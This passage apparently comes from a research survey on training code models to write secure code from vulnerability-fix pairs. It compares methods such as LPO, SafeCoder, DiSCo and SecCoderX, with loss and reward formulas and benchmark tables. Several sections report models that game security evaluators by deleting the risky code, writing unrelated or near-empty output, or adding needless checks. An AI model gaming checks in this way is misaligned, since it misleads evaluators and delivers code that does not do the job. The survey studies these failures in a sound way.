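$D$ measures how strongly the model prefers the changed tokens of the secure answer to those of the vulnerable one. $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the answers, $\beta$ scales the preference, and $\gamma$ is the margin that $D$ should exceed. The second part of the loss, weighted by $\alpha$, is a regulariser that applies supervised fine-tuning to the unchanged tokens of the secure answer. The published settings are $\beta = 10$, $\gamma = 5.4$ and $\alpha = 0.05$.

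The model also learns to write a short explanation of the security issue before the code. The explanation is the same for both answers, so the masks exclude it from the preference part.

Removing one component at a time from StarCoder2's training gave these results:

| Training | Insecure outputs on SecurityEval | Working programs on HumanEvalX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 31.6% | 38.2% |
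| Full LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| LPO without localisation | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| LPO without the regulariser | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| LPO without the explanation | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| LPO without initial fine-tuning | 12.1% | 35.5% |

Without localisation, LPO is the same as SimPO and was no better than fine-tuning alone, so nearly all the benefit of the preference stage came from the localisation masks. Without the regulariser, the model wrote fewer insecure programs but became worse at coding than before any training.

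GPT-4o wrote both versions in each pair to illustrate a specific weakness, so most of the difference between them probably concerned security. The table gives no evidence about pairs from commits that also contain edits unrelated to security.

Wang and colleagues used 803 mined pairs that He and Vechev had checked by hand. They trained one copy of each model to prefer the secure code and another to prefer the vulnerable code, then compared the changes in the weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. With supervised fine-tuning, the similarity was between 0.33 and 0.77 in all six models, so both copies had largely learned the same things, such as the style of the training code. With LPO, it was between −0.51 and −0.73 in four models and close to zero in the other two. But the preference losses for the two copies differ only in which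 version is preferred, so some opposition is inevitable. The result shows that LPO responds to the difference between the versions, but it doesn't show that the model understands this as a security difference.

### Repairs that only add code

If a repair only adds code, the mask marks nothing in the vulnerable version. He and Vechev ran into this problem when they marked individual characters, and they got better results by marking characters in secure functions and whole lines in vulnerable ones. Marking whole lines works for the web-page function repaired with `markupsafe.escape`, because the repair changes an existing line, but it doesn't help with the first repair of `set_label`, which only adds two new lines.

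For that pair, the second sum in $D$ is empty. The first is a sum of log-probabilities, which are never positive, so $D$ is at most zero and can't reach the margin of 5.4. The preference part then works almost exactly like supervised fine-tuning on the 15 added tokens. The model still learns to write the check, but it learns nothing from the vulnerable version. The decisive token in that version is the `memcpy` right after the opening brace, where the model starts copying without a check. The mask treats this token as unchanged because it also appears in the repaired function. A builder could mark it by hand or with a rule that includes the token just after each insertion.

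Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*. Their method, SRCode, first fine-tunes a model to find and repair vulnerabilities, then uses reinforcement learning on code that the model writes itself. A larger "teacher" model reads each program, picks out the tokens that implement security measures and judges whether the program is vulnerable. The reward for token $t$ in a program of $L$ tokens is

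$$r_t = r^{\text{orig}}_t + r^+_t + r^-_t.$$

The first term comes from an ordinary reward model. The second, $r^+_t$, is 0.2 for the security tokens and zero for the rest. The third, $r^-_t$, is zero if the program is secure. If it is vulnerable, every token receives $r_{\text{global}}/L$, where $r_{\text{global}}$ is a negative value that depends on the number and severity of the vulnerabilities. Quan and colleagues spread the penalty because vulnerabilities often come from missing logic, which they cannot trace to a single token.

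The two kinds of reward can differ greatly in size. A total penalty of 0.2 spread over 200 tokens is 0.001 per token, whereas a ten-token length check receives a reward of 2.0. The model might therefore learn to add unnecessary checks, unless the ordinary reward model discourages this.

When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model was trained with token rewards, 38.5% of its C and C++ programs on CWEval were both working and secure. Without the token rewards, 30.8% were, slightly below the 32.7% from the fine-tuning stage alone. These percentages are consistent with 20, 16 and 17 successes out of 52, so the gains may be only a few tasks. The vulnerable functions in the training data came from PrimeVul, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote the repairs, so the experiment does not test the maintainers' own fixes.

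A model can also learn which tokens matter. *DeepGuard* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to give each token a security score based on the language model's upper layers. The loss pushes the average score of the secure version above that of the vulnerable one by a set margin. Two other loss terms train the model to write the secure version and to keep its predictions close to the original model's. Learning the scores removes the need for a mask, but the network could still learn to separate the versions by an unrelated difference, such as added logging.

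### When the mask marks the wrong tokens

A difference mask marks everything that changed, whether or not it concerns security. In the three zstd pairs that only add debug logging, it marks only the logging calls. LPO would concentrate its preference training on those calls, which a model should not learn. The regulariser would train on the rest of the function, which is harmless but does not correct the mistake.

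Tangled commits cause a similar problem. In the Spring commit, only two of the 164 changed lines fixed the vulnerability. If the lines are about equally long, roughly 1% of the marked tokens concern security. In a smaller example from He and Vechev, a security commit to YARA, a tool for identifying malware, also renamed a function. The mask would include the new name, so training would favor it too.

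Masks therefore make clean pairs more useful but do little to fix bad ones. He and Vechev compared their 803 pairs with an unchecked set about 19 times as large from the same sources. Training on the smaller set gave better results for both security and working code. This is the closest available test of masks on noisy mined pairs, although the two sets differ in more than label accuracy.

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* offers further evidence from synthetic data. After LPO training on GPT-4o's uncorrected answers, more than a third of which were flawed, 30.7% of StarCoder2's outputs were insecure. Training on the corrected answers reduced this to 11.4%, and removing those that were still flawed brought no further improvement. LPO can apparently tolerate some bad pairs, but it lost most of its benefit when more than a third of the answers were flawed. BigVul has an even higher share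 of wrong labels. The comparison is imperfect because these chosen answers contained flaws rather than irrelevant edits, and the analysers that guided the corrections also scored the results.

For mined pairs, a better mask would mark only the tokens that a reviewer or a language model can connect to the vulnerability. The other changed tokens could go into the regulariser, or be left out of the loss entirely if they are useless outside the project. A builder could then keep a tangled function without constructing and compiling a cleaned-up version. The mask would not help with undecidable patches, since nobody can tell which of their tokens matter.

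### Human code and the model's own code

Even a perfect mask doesn't remove the mismatch between old human-written code and the code the model would write. BigVul's functions, for example, use libraries and conventions from 2019 and earlier.

Suppose a model assigns a log-probability of −120 to the fixed function, −121 to the vulnerable one, and −40 to a typical answer of its own. Training may reverse or widen the gap between the two functions without changing what the model writes. The model's own code will improve only if what it learns from these functions generalizes to the code it generates.

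Masks reduce this problem because the preference part of the loss ignores most of the old code. How a method treats the unchanged tokens then becomes important. LPO's regulariser trains the model to reproduce them, which pulls it towards the old project's style, whereas SVEN's KL term keeps the model close to its original predictions. SVEN's approach seems better suited to mined code, although it brings the trade-off that He and colleagues found.

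Human-written and model-written code may differ in their mistakes as well as their style. Xu and colleagues point out that programmers avoid most insecure practices before they commit their code, so those mistakes never reach the public record and are missing from a corpus of fixes. In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, the most common weaknesses in StarCoder2's code were operating-system command injection and hard-coded passwords or keys. SVEN's pairs include examples of the first but not the second.

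Xu and colleagues' method, ProSec, avoids both mismatches by taking the answers from the model that they want to train:

1. They write tasks that are likely to provoke a particular weakness.
2. They sample several programs from the model and keep those that a static analyser flags.
3. They tell the model what is wrong, ask it to repair the code and keep the repairs that pass the analyser.

ProSec compared a random subset of its dataset with an equal number of SafeCoder examples, training Phi-3-mini on each. Before training, 40.8% of the model's programs were vulnerable. This fell to 33.1% with the SafeCoder data and 28.9% with the ProSec data. The 4.2-point difference between the datasets is smaller than the difference masks made in the LPO experiment. The mismatch may not explain all of it, because the ProSec pairs also cover different tasks, and a static analyser both selected them and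 helped to score the results.

Xu and colleagues found that a model trained on its own code could start to use security functions everywhere, even where they made a program misbehave. They countered this with extra pairs for ordinary tasks, in which the normal program is chosen and the security-hardened one rejected. When they kept only a tenth of these extra pairs, about 6% of the model's programs were vulnerable, but its score on ordinary coding tasks fell from 42.8% to between 12% and 15%. Someone training on mined pairs could add similar examples, such as a function that needs no length check because the language already enforces the limit.

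## Measured effects on the code that models write

Training on vulnerability fixes usually reduces the number of alerts a static analyser raises about a model's code. But the trained models often write code that works less well. In several tests, they wrote fewer programs that both worked and were secure than they had before training.

### Early results: SVEN and SafeCoder

The largest gains from mined pairs came in 2023 and 2024, from small, selected sets. He and Vechev trained SVEN on 803 hand-checked pairs. Before training, the 2.7-billion-parameter model CodeGen wrote secure code in 59.1% of attempts. SVEN's vectors for secure code raised this to 92.3%, and its vectors for vulnerable code lowered it to 36.8%. Because both sets of vectors came from the same pairs, and the two halves of a pair share a project and a programming style, the model must have learned something about how the halves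 differ.

SafeCoder, by He, Vero and colleagues, trained models on 1,268 mined pairs, including SVEN's. The reported improvement in code security was about 30 percentage points, and scores on general coding tests hardly changed.

Both studies used CodeQL to judge whether the code was secure, mostly on prompts designed to provoke weaknesses that also occur in the training pairs. The researchers used separate, general tasks to test whether the models' code worked, so the results don't show how many of the secure programs did what the prompt asked.

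### Training on the repaired half alone

In the journal version of their study, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on only the repaired code from their 4,900 C and C++ commits, not the vulnerable code. The share of secure code rose by at most 6.4 percentage points in C and 5.0 in C++. These gains are far smaller than SVEN's, although SVEN used far fewer commits.

The test used 52 unfinished programs, half in C and half in C++, each of which a careless programmer might complete insecurely. Every model completed each program 30 times, and CodeQL checked the completions that compiled. Excluding those that did not compile makes a large difference to the results. An earlier version of the study, in which the best C++ gain was 5.4 points, includes the counts for two models. For each model, the table shows the training data that produced the highest share of secure completions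 with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights.

| Model and language | Training data | Compiled, of 780 | Secure, of those that compiled | Secure, of all 780 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen2-7B, C | Blocks | 720 → 711 | 56.0% → 62.4% | 51.7% → 56.9% |
| CodeGen2-7B, C++ | Functions | 625 → 536 | 62.4% → 64.2% | 50.0% → 44.1% |
| CodeLlama-7B, C | Blocks | 734 → 654 | 60.4% → 60.7% | 56.8% → 50.9% |
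| CodeLlama-7B, C++ | Functions | 643 → 527 | 59.7% → 65.1% | 49.2% → 44.0% |

In three of the four cases, the models wrote fewer programs that both compiled and passed CodeQL than they had before training. Undeclared identifiers were the most common reason that code failed to compile, perhaps because the models had learned to call helper functions that exist only in the original projects.

CodeLlama avoided this loss when it was trained on C++ blocks with IA3, a method that changes even fewer weights. It produced 655 programs that compiled, and 421 of them were secure. Those 421 made up 54.0% of all attempts, up from 49.2% before training. Changing all the weights did the most damage, cutting the share of code that compiled by an average of 10% in C and 24% in C++.

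Junjie Li and colleagues also compared training on whole files, functions, blocks and lines. In seven of eight combinations of model, method and language, at least one smaller unit gave a higher share of secure code than whole files, and blocks were the best unit in four. For CodeGen2 in C with LoRA, the shares were 58.8% with files, 60.1% with functions, 62.4% with blocks and 59.1% with lines. Smaller units contain less unrelated code, which may explain the advantage. But the same commits yield more than five times as many blocks as files, and training made two passes over the data in each case, so training on blocks also used many more examples.

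In the experiment on dataset size, using more commits did not consistently help. The dataset had up to 507 commits that fix memory-buffer errors (CWE-119), and the models were tested on three prompts, with 30 completions each. The share of CodeGen2's C programs that were secure rose from 62.5% with 100 commits to 83.3% with 500, but in C++ the share fell from 81.2% with 100 commits to 62.5% with all 507. CodeLlama did best with 200 commits in C and 400 in C++. Each of these figures is based on about 55 to 80 programs that compiled, so it is uncertain by roughly ten points in either direction, and three prompts are too few to represent CWE-119 as a whole.

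On a general C++ coding test, CodeGen2 solved 9.9% of tasks before LoRA training and between 7.1% and 9.1% after it. The researchers concluded that training had not reduced correctness. However, they compared the models one task at a time, with ten attempts at each, so they could have detected only a large change on a single task.

### DiSCo and other synthetic pairs

Synthetic pairs have usually given larger gains on analyser tests. The dataset from *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, called DiSCo, was built in four steps:

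1. Its builders collected 534 descriptions of security problems from MITRE's website and the manuals of CodeQL and Bandit, and listed 75 Python libraries that programmers often use insecurely.
2. They combined a problem with a library in each request to GPT-4o.
3. GPT-4o wrote a programming task, an insecure answer, a secure answer and an explanation of each.
4. CodeQL and Bandit checked the secure answer, and GPT-4o revised it once in response to their alerts.

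The result was 9,987 Python pairs that cover 431 CWE types. SafeCoder's mined examples, apart from those it took from SVEN, cover 23.

The table gives the share of StarCoder2-7B's outputs in which CodeQL or Bandit found at least one problem, and the share of general tasks the model solved. LLMSecEval describes security-sensitive tasks in plain English, and Asleep uses scenarios from an early study of GitHub Copilot.

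| Training | Insecure: SecurityEval | Insecure: LLMSecEval | Insecure: Asleep | Insecure: DiSCo's test set | Solved: HumanEvalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 65.8% | 100.0% | 32.7% | 33.2% |
| SafeCoder | 49.8% | 68.6% | 86.7% | 40.3% | 42.1% |
| SFT on DiSCo | 31.6% | 40.1% | 93.6% | 20.5% | 38.2% |
| LPO on DiSCo | 11.4% | 12.6% | 59.8% | 16.3% | 38.9% |

SafeCoder improved Mistral-7B on all four security tests, but it improved StarCoder2, Phi-2 and CodeLlama-7B on only two and made them worse on the other two. On SecurityEval, it reduced insecure outputs by 4 to 7 percentage points for every model. On LLMSecEval, it increased them for three of the four models, including CodeLlama-7B, whose rate rose from 47.8% to 69.2%.

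These results differ greatly from SafeCoder's original gain of about 30 points, partly because the scoring is stricter. Earlier tests checked only for the weakness that a prompt was meant to provoke, whereas this one counted any alert. A program from a SafeCoder model that had learned to avoid SQL injection would still count as insecure if it contained a hard-coded password.

Other comparisons also favour synthetic pairs. When Xu and colleagues compared datasets of equal size, ProSec's data reduced vulnerable code more than SafeCoder's did. Secure-Instruct, a 2025 dataset, contains vulnerable and secure examples written by a language model, along with matching instructions. On a benchmark from the same researchers, it raised the share of secure code by about 14 points on average over the original models, about 8 points more than SafeCoder did. Each synthetic dataset's developers ran the comparison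 themselves.

### Errors in the secure answers

GPT-4o's secure answers were often flawed, which gave the builders of DiSCo a way to measure how much such errors matter. They trained StarCoder2 with LPO on four versions of the dataset:

| Version of the data | Secure answers that still had an alert | Insecure outputs on SecurityEval | Solved on HumanEvalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's first answers | 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
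| After one revision | 12.7% | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| After one revision, flawed pairs removed | 0% | 11.7% | 37.9% |
| After three revisions | 9.4% | 12.2% | 36.5% |

LPO with the unrevised answers did barely better than supervised fine-tuning on the revised ones. Increasing the number of revisions from one to three made the model slightly worse because GPT-4o began to write needlessly complicated code.

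The model's tolerance of the remaining 12.7% may not carry over to mined pairs. In DiSCo, an "error" means that the chosen answer triggers an alert, sometimes for a problem unrelated to the task. The rejected answer may still be worse, so the pair can still rank the two correctly. A wrongly labelled mined pair, however, often contains no security difference.

Some of the 19-point improvement after one revision probably reflects what CodeQL and Bandit detect, since the two tools guided the revisions and scored the results.

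### Does DPO add anything to SFT?

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) has the clearest comparison of SFT and DPO for secure coding. All of its preference pairs came from GPT-4o rather than from commits. The DPO runs presumably started from the fine-tuned model, as the LPO runs did, so the comparison would measure what DPO adds to SFT.

On average it added almost nothing. Each cell below gives the share of insecure outputs after SFT and then after DPO:

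| Model | SecurityEval | Asleep | LLMSecEval | DiSCo's test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 29.3% / 27.5% | 64.3% / 64.1% | 36.8% / 36.8% | 20.4% / 20.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 31.1% / 29.9% | 83.0% / 85.0% | 42.5% / 41.0% | 20.4% / 23.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.4% / 27.8% | 84.7% / 86.3% | 35.8% / 35.0% | 21.3% / 17.4% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 31.6% / 31.8% | 93.6% / 92.2% | 40.1% / 38.8% | 20.5% / 20.8% |

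DPO did better in eight of the 16 comparisons and worse in six, and the average improvement was 0.3 points. LPO, which applies the preference loss only to the changed tokens, improved on SFT by an average of 13 points. But Mistral's score on HumanEvalX fell from 37.1% after SFT to 28.7% after LPO, just above its score before any training.

The vulnerable half of a pair can therefore be valuable, but ordinary DPO made little use of it. Mined pairs would probably be even harder for DPO, since they contain more changes unrelated to security, but this experiment did not test that.

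### PrimeVul+: real flaws, model-written repairs

Quan and colleagues took 3,289 vulnerable functions, covering 14 types of weakness, from the real fix pairs in PrimeVul and replaced the original fixes with repairs written by DeepSeek-R1. The model reviewed its own repairs over several rounds, CodeQL checked them, and people examined a sample.

This hybrid approach can avoid the unrelated edits and incomplete fixes found in some maintainers' commits, but it loses the maintainers' knowledge of the project. If the original flaw depended on a caller outside the function, DeepSeek-R1 may have repaired something else, and CodeQL might not detect the mistake.

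Commits don't include prompts, so DeepSeek-R1 supplied those too. Some describe what a function should do in terms that lead a programmer towards the unsafe pattern. Others give the opening lines of harmless code for the model to continue. The finished dataset, PrimeVul+, has 2,500 tasks, each of which involves finding a vulnerability, repairing one, or writing secure code.

Quan and colleagues used only the first two kinds for supervised fine-tuning, and kept the writing tasks for reinforcement learning. The results of the fine-tuning stage therefore help to answer whether practice at repair improves a model's new code:

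| Model | Working and secure: CWEval, C and C++ | Secure: CodeLMSec | Secure: CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.9% → 32.7% | 75.9% → 86.0% | 61.9% → 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25.0% → 30.8% | 57.4% → 82.5% | 57.9% → 62.9% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 13.5% → 26.9% | 67.2% → 83.0% | 62.9% → 73.8% |

Every score rose, so some of what the models learned from repair carried over to writing code. If CWEval has 52 tasks in C and C++, as the percentages suggest, the gains are two, three and seven tasks. Only CodeLlama's gain is large enough to be convincing by itself. In a separate test of the full system, removing the repair tasks lowered the share of secure code on CodeLMSec from 88.7% to 83.2%.

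CodeLMSec relies on CodeQL, which also checked the repairs in the training data. CWEval runs the programs, so its smaller gains are better evidence.

### More secure, less useful

The same study shows why a rising security rate can mislead. Quan and colleagues trained three models on data from DiSCo and SafeCoder as well. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the results were:

| Training | Secure: CodeLMSec | Secure: CyberSecEval | Working and secure: CWEval |
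|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 61.9% | 28.9% |
| DiSCo | 80.0% | 57.9% | 23.1% |
| SafeCoder | 87.2% | 70.8% | 19.2% |
| SRCode (PrimeVul+ with reinforcement learning) | 88.7% | 74.8% | 38.5% |

SafeCoder raised both security rates by about ten points, but the combined score, the share of programs that both work and are secure, fell by a third. The same happened with the smaller Qwen model, whose combined score fell from 21.2% to 13.5%. DeepSeek-Coder's score fell slightly, from 25.0% to 23.1%. DiSCo lowered the combined score of all three models by four to six points, but it contains only Python and this test used only C and C++.

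Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, found the same pattern with SafeCoder and ProSec. They measured an effective safety rate,

$$\text{ESR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if program $i$ is secure and 0 otherwise, and $f_i$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well it does its job. A secure program that passes half of its functional tests therefore counts as half a success. These are the results on CyberSecEval:

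| Model | Training | Secure | Average score for function | Effective safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | None | 64.5% | 36.3% | 21.0% |
| | ProSec | 77.0% | 13.9% | 9.6% |
| | SafeCoder | 79.1% | 25.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | None | 62.4% | 45.6% | 26.5% |
| | ProSec | 71.7% | 22.7% | 14.4% |
| | SafeCoder | 70.2% | 35.6% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None | 61.5% | 54.3% | 32.0% |
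| | ProSec | 69.3% | 25.7% | 16.1% |
| | SafeCoder | 67.9% | 39.4% | 24.3% |

On CyberSecEval, all six trained models wrote more secure code than before but had a lower effective safety rate. Because CyberSecEval has no functional tests, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how well each program met the request. Both methods also lowered every model's effective rate on CWEval, which has functional tests.

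One way to write secure but useless code is to leave out the dangerous part of the task. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, found that models trained or steered to write secure code often deleted the vulnerable lines or wrote something unrelated to the request. A subtler failure appears in one of the CWEval tasks that Quan and colleagues examined. The function had to read an array index from a string and return −1 if the index was invalid. A model trained by reinforcement learning without token-level rewards included the right bounds check but stopped the whole program, much like this:

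```c
if (index < 0 || index >= size)
    exit(EXIT_FAILURE);   /* the task required: return -1 */
```

An analyser that checks for out-of-bounds reads would accept this code, but in a server the code would let anyone who can send a bad index shut the program down.

Wu and colleagues found that SafeCoder raised CodeLlama-7B's score on HumanEval+, a general coding test, from 26.0% to 34.9% but lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's from 79.9% to 62.1%. The fix pairs may not be responsible for all of the drop, since SafeCoder also trains on ordinary programming instructions, which can help a weak model but hold back a stronger one. Training another copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on those instructions alone would show how much of the drop they cause.

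The ProSec result for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is flawed because ProSec depends on training each model on its own answers, but the researchers had no ProSec data for this model and used the set made for CodeLlama. ProSec also did badly on the other two models, so this mismatch cannot fully explain its poor results.

### Mined pairs as training data for a judge

Wu and colleagues' own method, SecCoderX, uses mined pairs to train a separate reward model, which then judges code that the main model writes. The main model is not trained to imitate either half of a pair.

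The reward model is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on about 37,000 labelled functions from PrimeVul and CrossVul, with explanations by GPT-4.1. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on R2Vul, another vulnerability corpus, with a reward for each correct verdict. When it judges a program, its input also includes the CWE type to look for.

The mined functions also served as a source of prompts. Given a vulnerable function, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed five or ten kinds of project in which similar code might occur, then wrote programming tasks for those projects that were likely to provoke the same weakness. This produced about 24,000 prompts in five languages. The method is another way to avoid the missing-prompt problem, and because the main model writes every answer itself, there is no mismatch with old human code.

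During training, the main model made ten attempts at each task. The reward for an attempt was

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}}).$$

The format reward $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the code is in a proper code block. The security reward $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the reward model detects no vulnerability and 0 if it detects one. The other two terms compare the new program with the one the model wrote before training. The length reward $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the new program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer, and drops to −2 for extreme changes. The similarity score $r_{\text{ast}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the original program's syntactic structure remains.

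With some invented similarity scores, three attempts would earn:

| Attempt | $r_{\text{fmt}}$ | $r_{\text{vul}}$ | $r_{\text{len}}$ | $r_{\text{ast}}$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, close to the original program | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Insecure, close to the original program | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Almost empty, so nothing to flag | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |

The product at the end of the formula turns the security reward into a penalty when the program is far too short. This blocks the easiest way to satisfy a security judge, which is to write very little code, but it relies on the original answer having more or less worked.

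SecCoderX raised the effective safety rate, averaged over CyberSecEval and CWEval, for all three models. CodeLlama's rate rose from 20.0% to 21.9%, the smaller Qwen model's from 28.4% to 31.9% and the larger one's from 32.5% to 35.8%. The gains were modest, and on CWEval alone CodeLlama's rate fell slightly, but SecCoderX avoided the large losses that SafeCoder and ProSec caused in the same tests.

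The reward model is weak at telling vulnerable functions from their fixed versions in real fix pairs. On 870 functions from PrimeVul, it caught 80.7% of the vulnerable ones, but only 50.3% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. These are probably the same 435 pairs used in *VulAgent* (2025), a study of vulnerability detection by teams of AI agents. If so, the reward model also flagged about 80% of the fixed versions and classified only 50.5% of the functions correctly. Flagging every function would then have given a higher F1 score, 66.7% instead of 62.0%.

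Such a judge can still help, because training compares ten attempts at the same task. If the judge flags all ten, the security reward favours none of them, so the model learns about security only from tasks where the verdicts differ. When Wu and colleagues removed the security reward, the share of secure programs fell by 6.0 points and the effective safety rate by 2.6 points. The reward model evidently detects something useful in model-written code, even though it does little better than chance on PrimeVul's pairs and better on the other corpora. A judge that could tell real fixes from real flaws might well produce larger gains.

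### Why the datasets are hard to compare

No fair ranking of mined, synthetic and hybrid pairs is possible from these results, because the studies changed several things at once.

| Training data | Size | Languages | Who wrote the repairs | Training method | Same analyser for data and scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 803 pairs | C/C++, Python | Maintainers | Masked contrastive loss | No |
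| SafeCoder | 1,268 pairs | Six | Maintainers | Masked SFT and unlikelihood | CodeQL, in the original study |
| Junjie Li and colleagues' set | 4,900 commits | C/C++ | Maintainers | SFT on repaired code | No |
| DiSCo | 9,987 pairs | Python | GPT-4o | SFT, DPO, SimPO or LPO | CodeQL and Bandit |
| ProSec | Differs by model | C/C++, Java, JavaScript, Python | The model in training | Preference training | Yes, in the original study |
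| PrimeVul+ | 2,500 tasks | C/C++ | DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, then reinforcement learning | CodeQL on CodeLMSec; not on CWEval |

DiSCo has almost eight times as many pairs as SafeCoder. Its pairs are all in Python, as are the four security tests where it beat SafeCoder. DiSCo lost much of its advantage when the test changed to C and C++. In a comparison of ProSec and SafeCoder using equal-sized datasets, the gap was only 4.2 points.

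The training method accounts for only part of DiSCo's lead. Even with plain SFT on DiSCo's data, 31.6% of StarCoder2's outputs on SecurityEval were insecure, compared with 49.8% for SafeCoder. The remaining 18 points could come from the number of pairs, the wider range of weaknesses, the language, GPT-4o's explanations or the use of analysers in correcting the data.

GPT-4o's score suggests that the analysers matter. In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, 53.2% of its outputs on SecurityEval were insecure, even with a security reminder in the prompt, compared with 11.4% for StarCoder2 trained with LPO on GPT-4o's answers. A student can outperform its teacher this way if the teacher writes better code when told which weakness to avoid, as GPT-4o was for DiSCo. But the training data had also passed through the same two analysers that later scored the test. GPT-4o was still much better at programming,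 solving 87.7% of the HumanEvalX tasks compared with StarCoder2's 38.9%.

Tests that run the code, such as CWEval, are the best basis for comparing studies because their scores don't depend on an analyser. On those tests, training on SafeCoder's mined pairs, which were mostly checked by hand, lowered the combined score of every model that Quan and colleagues or Wu and colleagues retrained. Fine-tuning on PrimeVul+ raised the combined score of all three models. This suggests that pairing real flaws with new repairs works better than pairing them with the original fixes, but the two datasets also differ in language, prompts and training tasks.

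### The missing experiment

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, isolates the effect of DPO on unaltered pairs from CVEfixes, BigVul or PrimeVul. Several come close. He and Vechev used real pairs from BigVul, but selected them by hand and used their own loss. Wang and colleagues used the same 803 pairs, but trained with LPO instead of DPO. Junjie Li and colleagues used ordinary corpora and discarded the vulnerable half. Quan and colleagues kept PrimeVul's vulnerable functions and discarded the maintainers' repairs. Wen and colleagues used preference training on real pairs to make ReVD, but the answers were explanations, and the tests measured how well the model detected flaws.

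A direct test would train copies of one model on the same PrimeVul pairs, with the same prompts and the same number of training steps:

| Training | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| SFT on the fixed functions | What the model learns without rejected answers |
| SFT, then DPO | What the vulnerable versions add |
| SFT, then DPO with a random half of the pairs reversed | How much of any change comes from DPO itself, whatever the labels |
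| SFT, then DPO on GPT-written repairs of the same functions | Whether maintainers' repairs are better or worse training data |
| SFT, then LPO on the original pairs | Whether masks rescue the signal |

Scoring should use tests that run the programs and would need more C and C++ tasks than CWEval offers. With 52 tasks, a score of 30% has a margin of error of about 12 points, twice the largest gain that Junjie Li and colleagues measured.

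## General secure coding or remembered patches

A model that writes fewer insecure programs after training on fix pairs may have learned a single patch, a general habit of secure coding, or something in between. The usual benchmarks seldom distinguish these possibilities because they mostly test weaknesses that also occur in the training data.

### Four possible outcomes

The repair of `set_label` adds a length check before a call to `memcpy`. A model trained on that pair could end up in any of four states:

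- It recalls the patch. It writes the check when it sees the start of `set_label`, but not in another function with the same flaw.
- It learns a local template, such as comparing the length with `sizeof` before calling `memcpy`. It may then use the template where it is wrong. If the destination is a pointer instead of an array, `sizeof` gives the size of the pointer, usually 8 bytes.
- It learns one weakness category. It avoids out-of-bounds writes however they arise, for example in a loop that fills an array one element at a time.
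- It acquires a general habit of limiting what outside input can do. It then writes safer database queries too, although no training pair involved SQL.

Each outcome predicts different results on new tasks:

| Would the model write secure code for this task? | Recalled patch | Local template | One category | General habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `set_label` itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `set_label` with every name changed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
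| `memcpy` into an array in another project | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `memcpy` through a pointer | No | No, wrong check | Yes | Yes |
| A loop that fills an array | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A database query that includes user input | No | No | No | Yes |

Real models will give mixed results, since they can memorise one pair and generalise from another. The last row is also hard to test because CWE categories overlap. CWE-119, the general category of memory-buffer errors, includes both out-of-bounds reads and out-of-bounds writes, so an "unseen" CWE in a test may be closely related to one the model was trained on.

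### Recalling a patch

VulRepair clearly relied on remembered patches, since its score fell sharply when Yadav and Wilson removed the overlap between its training and test data. Evidently, a small model fine-tuned on BigVul and CVEfixes can memorise patches.

A patch may also have been in a large language model's pretraining data before anyone made a preference pair from it. Public code makes up much of the pretraining data for programming. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security research on AI for code, lists one such dataset, Stack v2, which has more than three billion files from the Software Heritage archive. A well-known fix can appear many times in such data, because the original project keeps the fixed function in later releases, other projects copy it, and advisories and blog posts quote the change. The vulnerable version often also survives in forks that nobody has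 updated.

Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) was a missing length check in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read a server's memory. The repair included these lines:

```c
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length)
    return 0; /* silently discard per RFC 6520 sec. 4 */
```

A model that writes a check equivalent to the one in the patch may have inferred the danger. If it also reproduces the patch's comment word for word, the patch was almost certainly in its training data.

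The DPO loss does not reveal this kind of exposure, because it starts at the same value for every pair. A developer can check for it before training by giving the reference model the first half of each fixed function and measuring how much of the real continuation it reproduces.

Another test compares repair scores on vulnerabilities from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date of its newest training data. A drop is not enough by itself, because newer vulnerabilities may be harder. A second model with a later cutoff can correct for that:

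$$\text{exposure effect} = (A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}}) - (B_{\text{old}} - B_{\text{new}})$$

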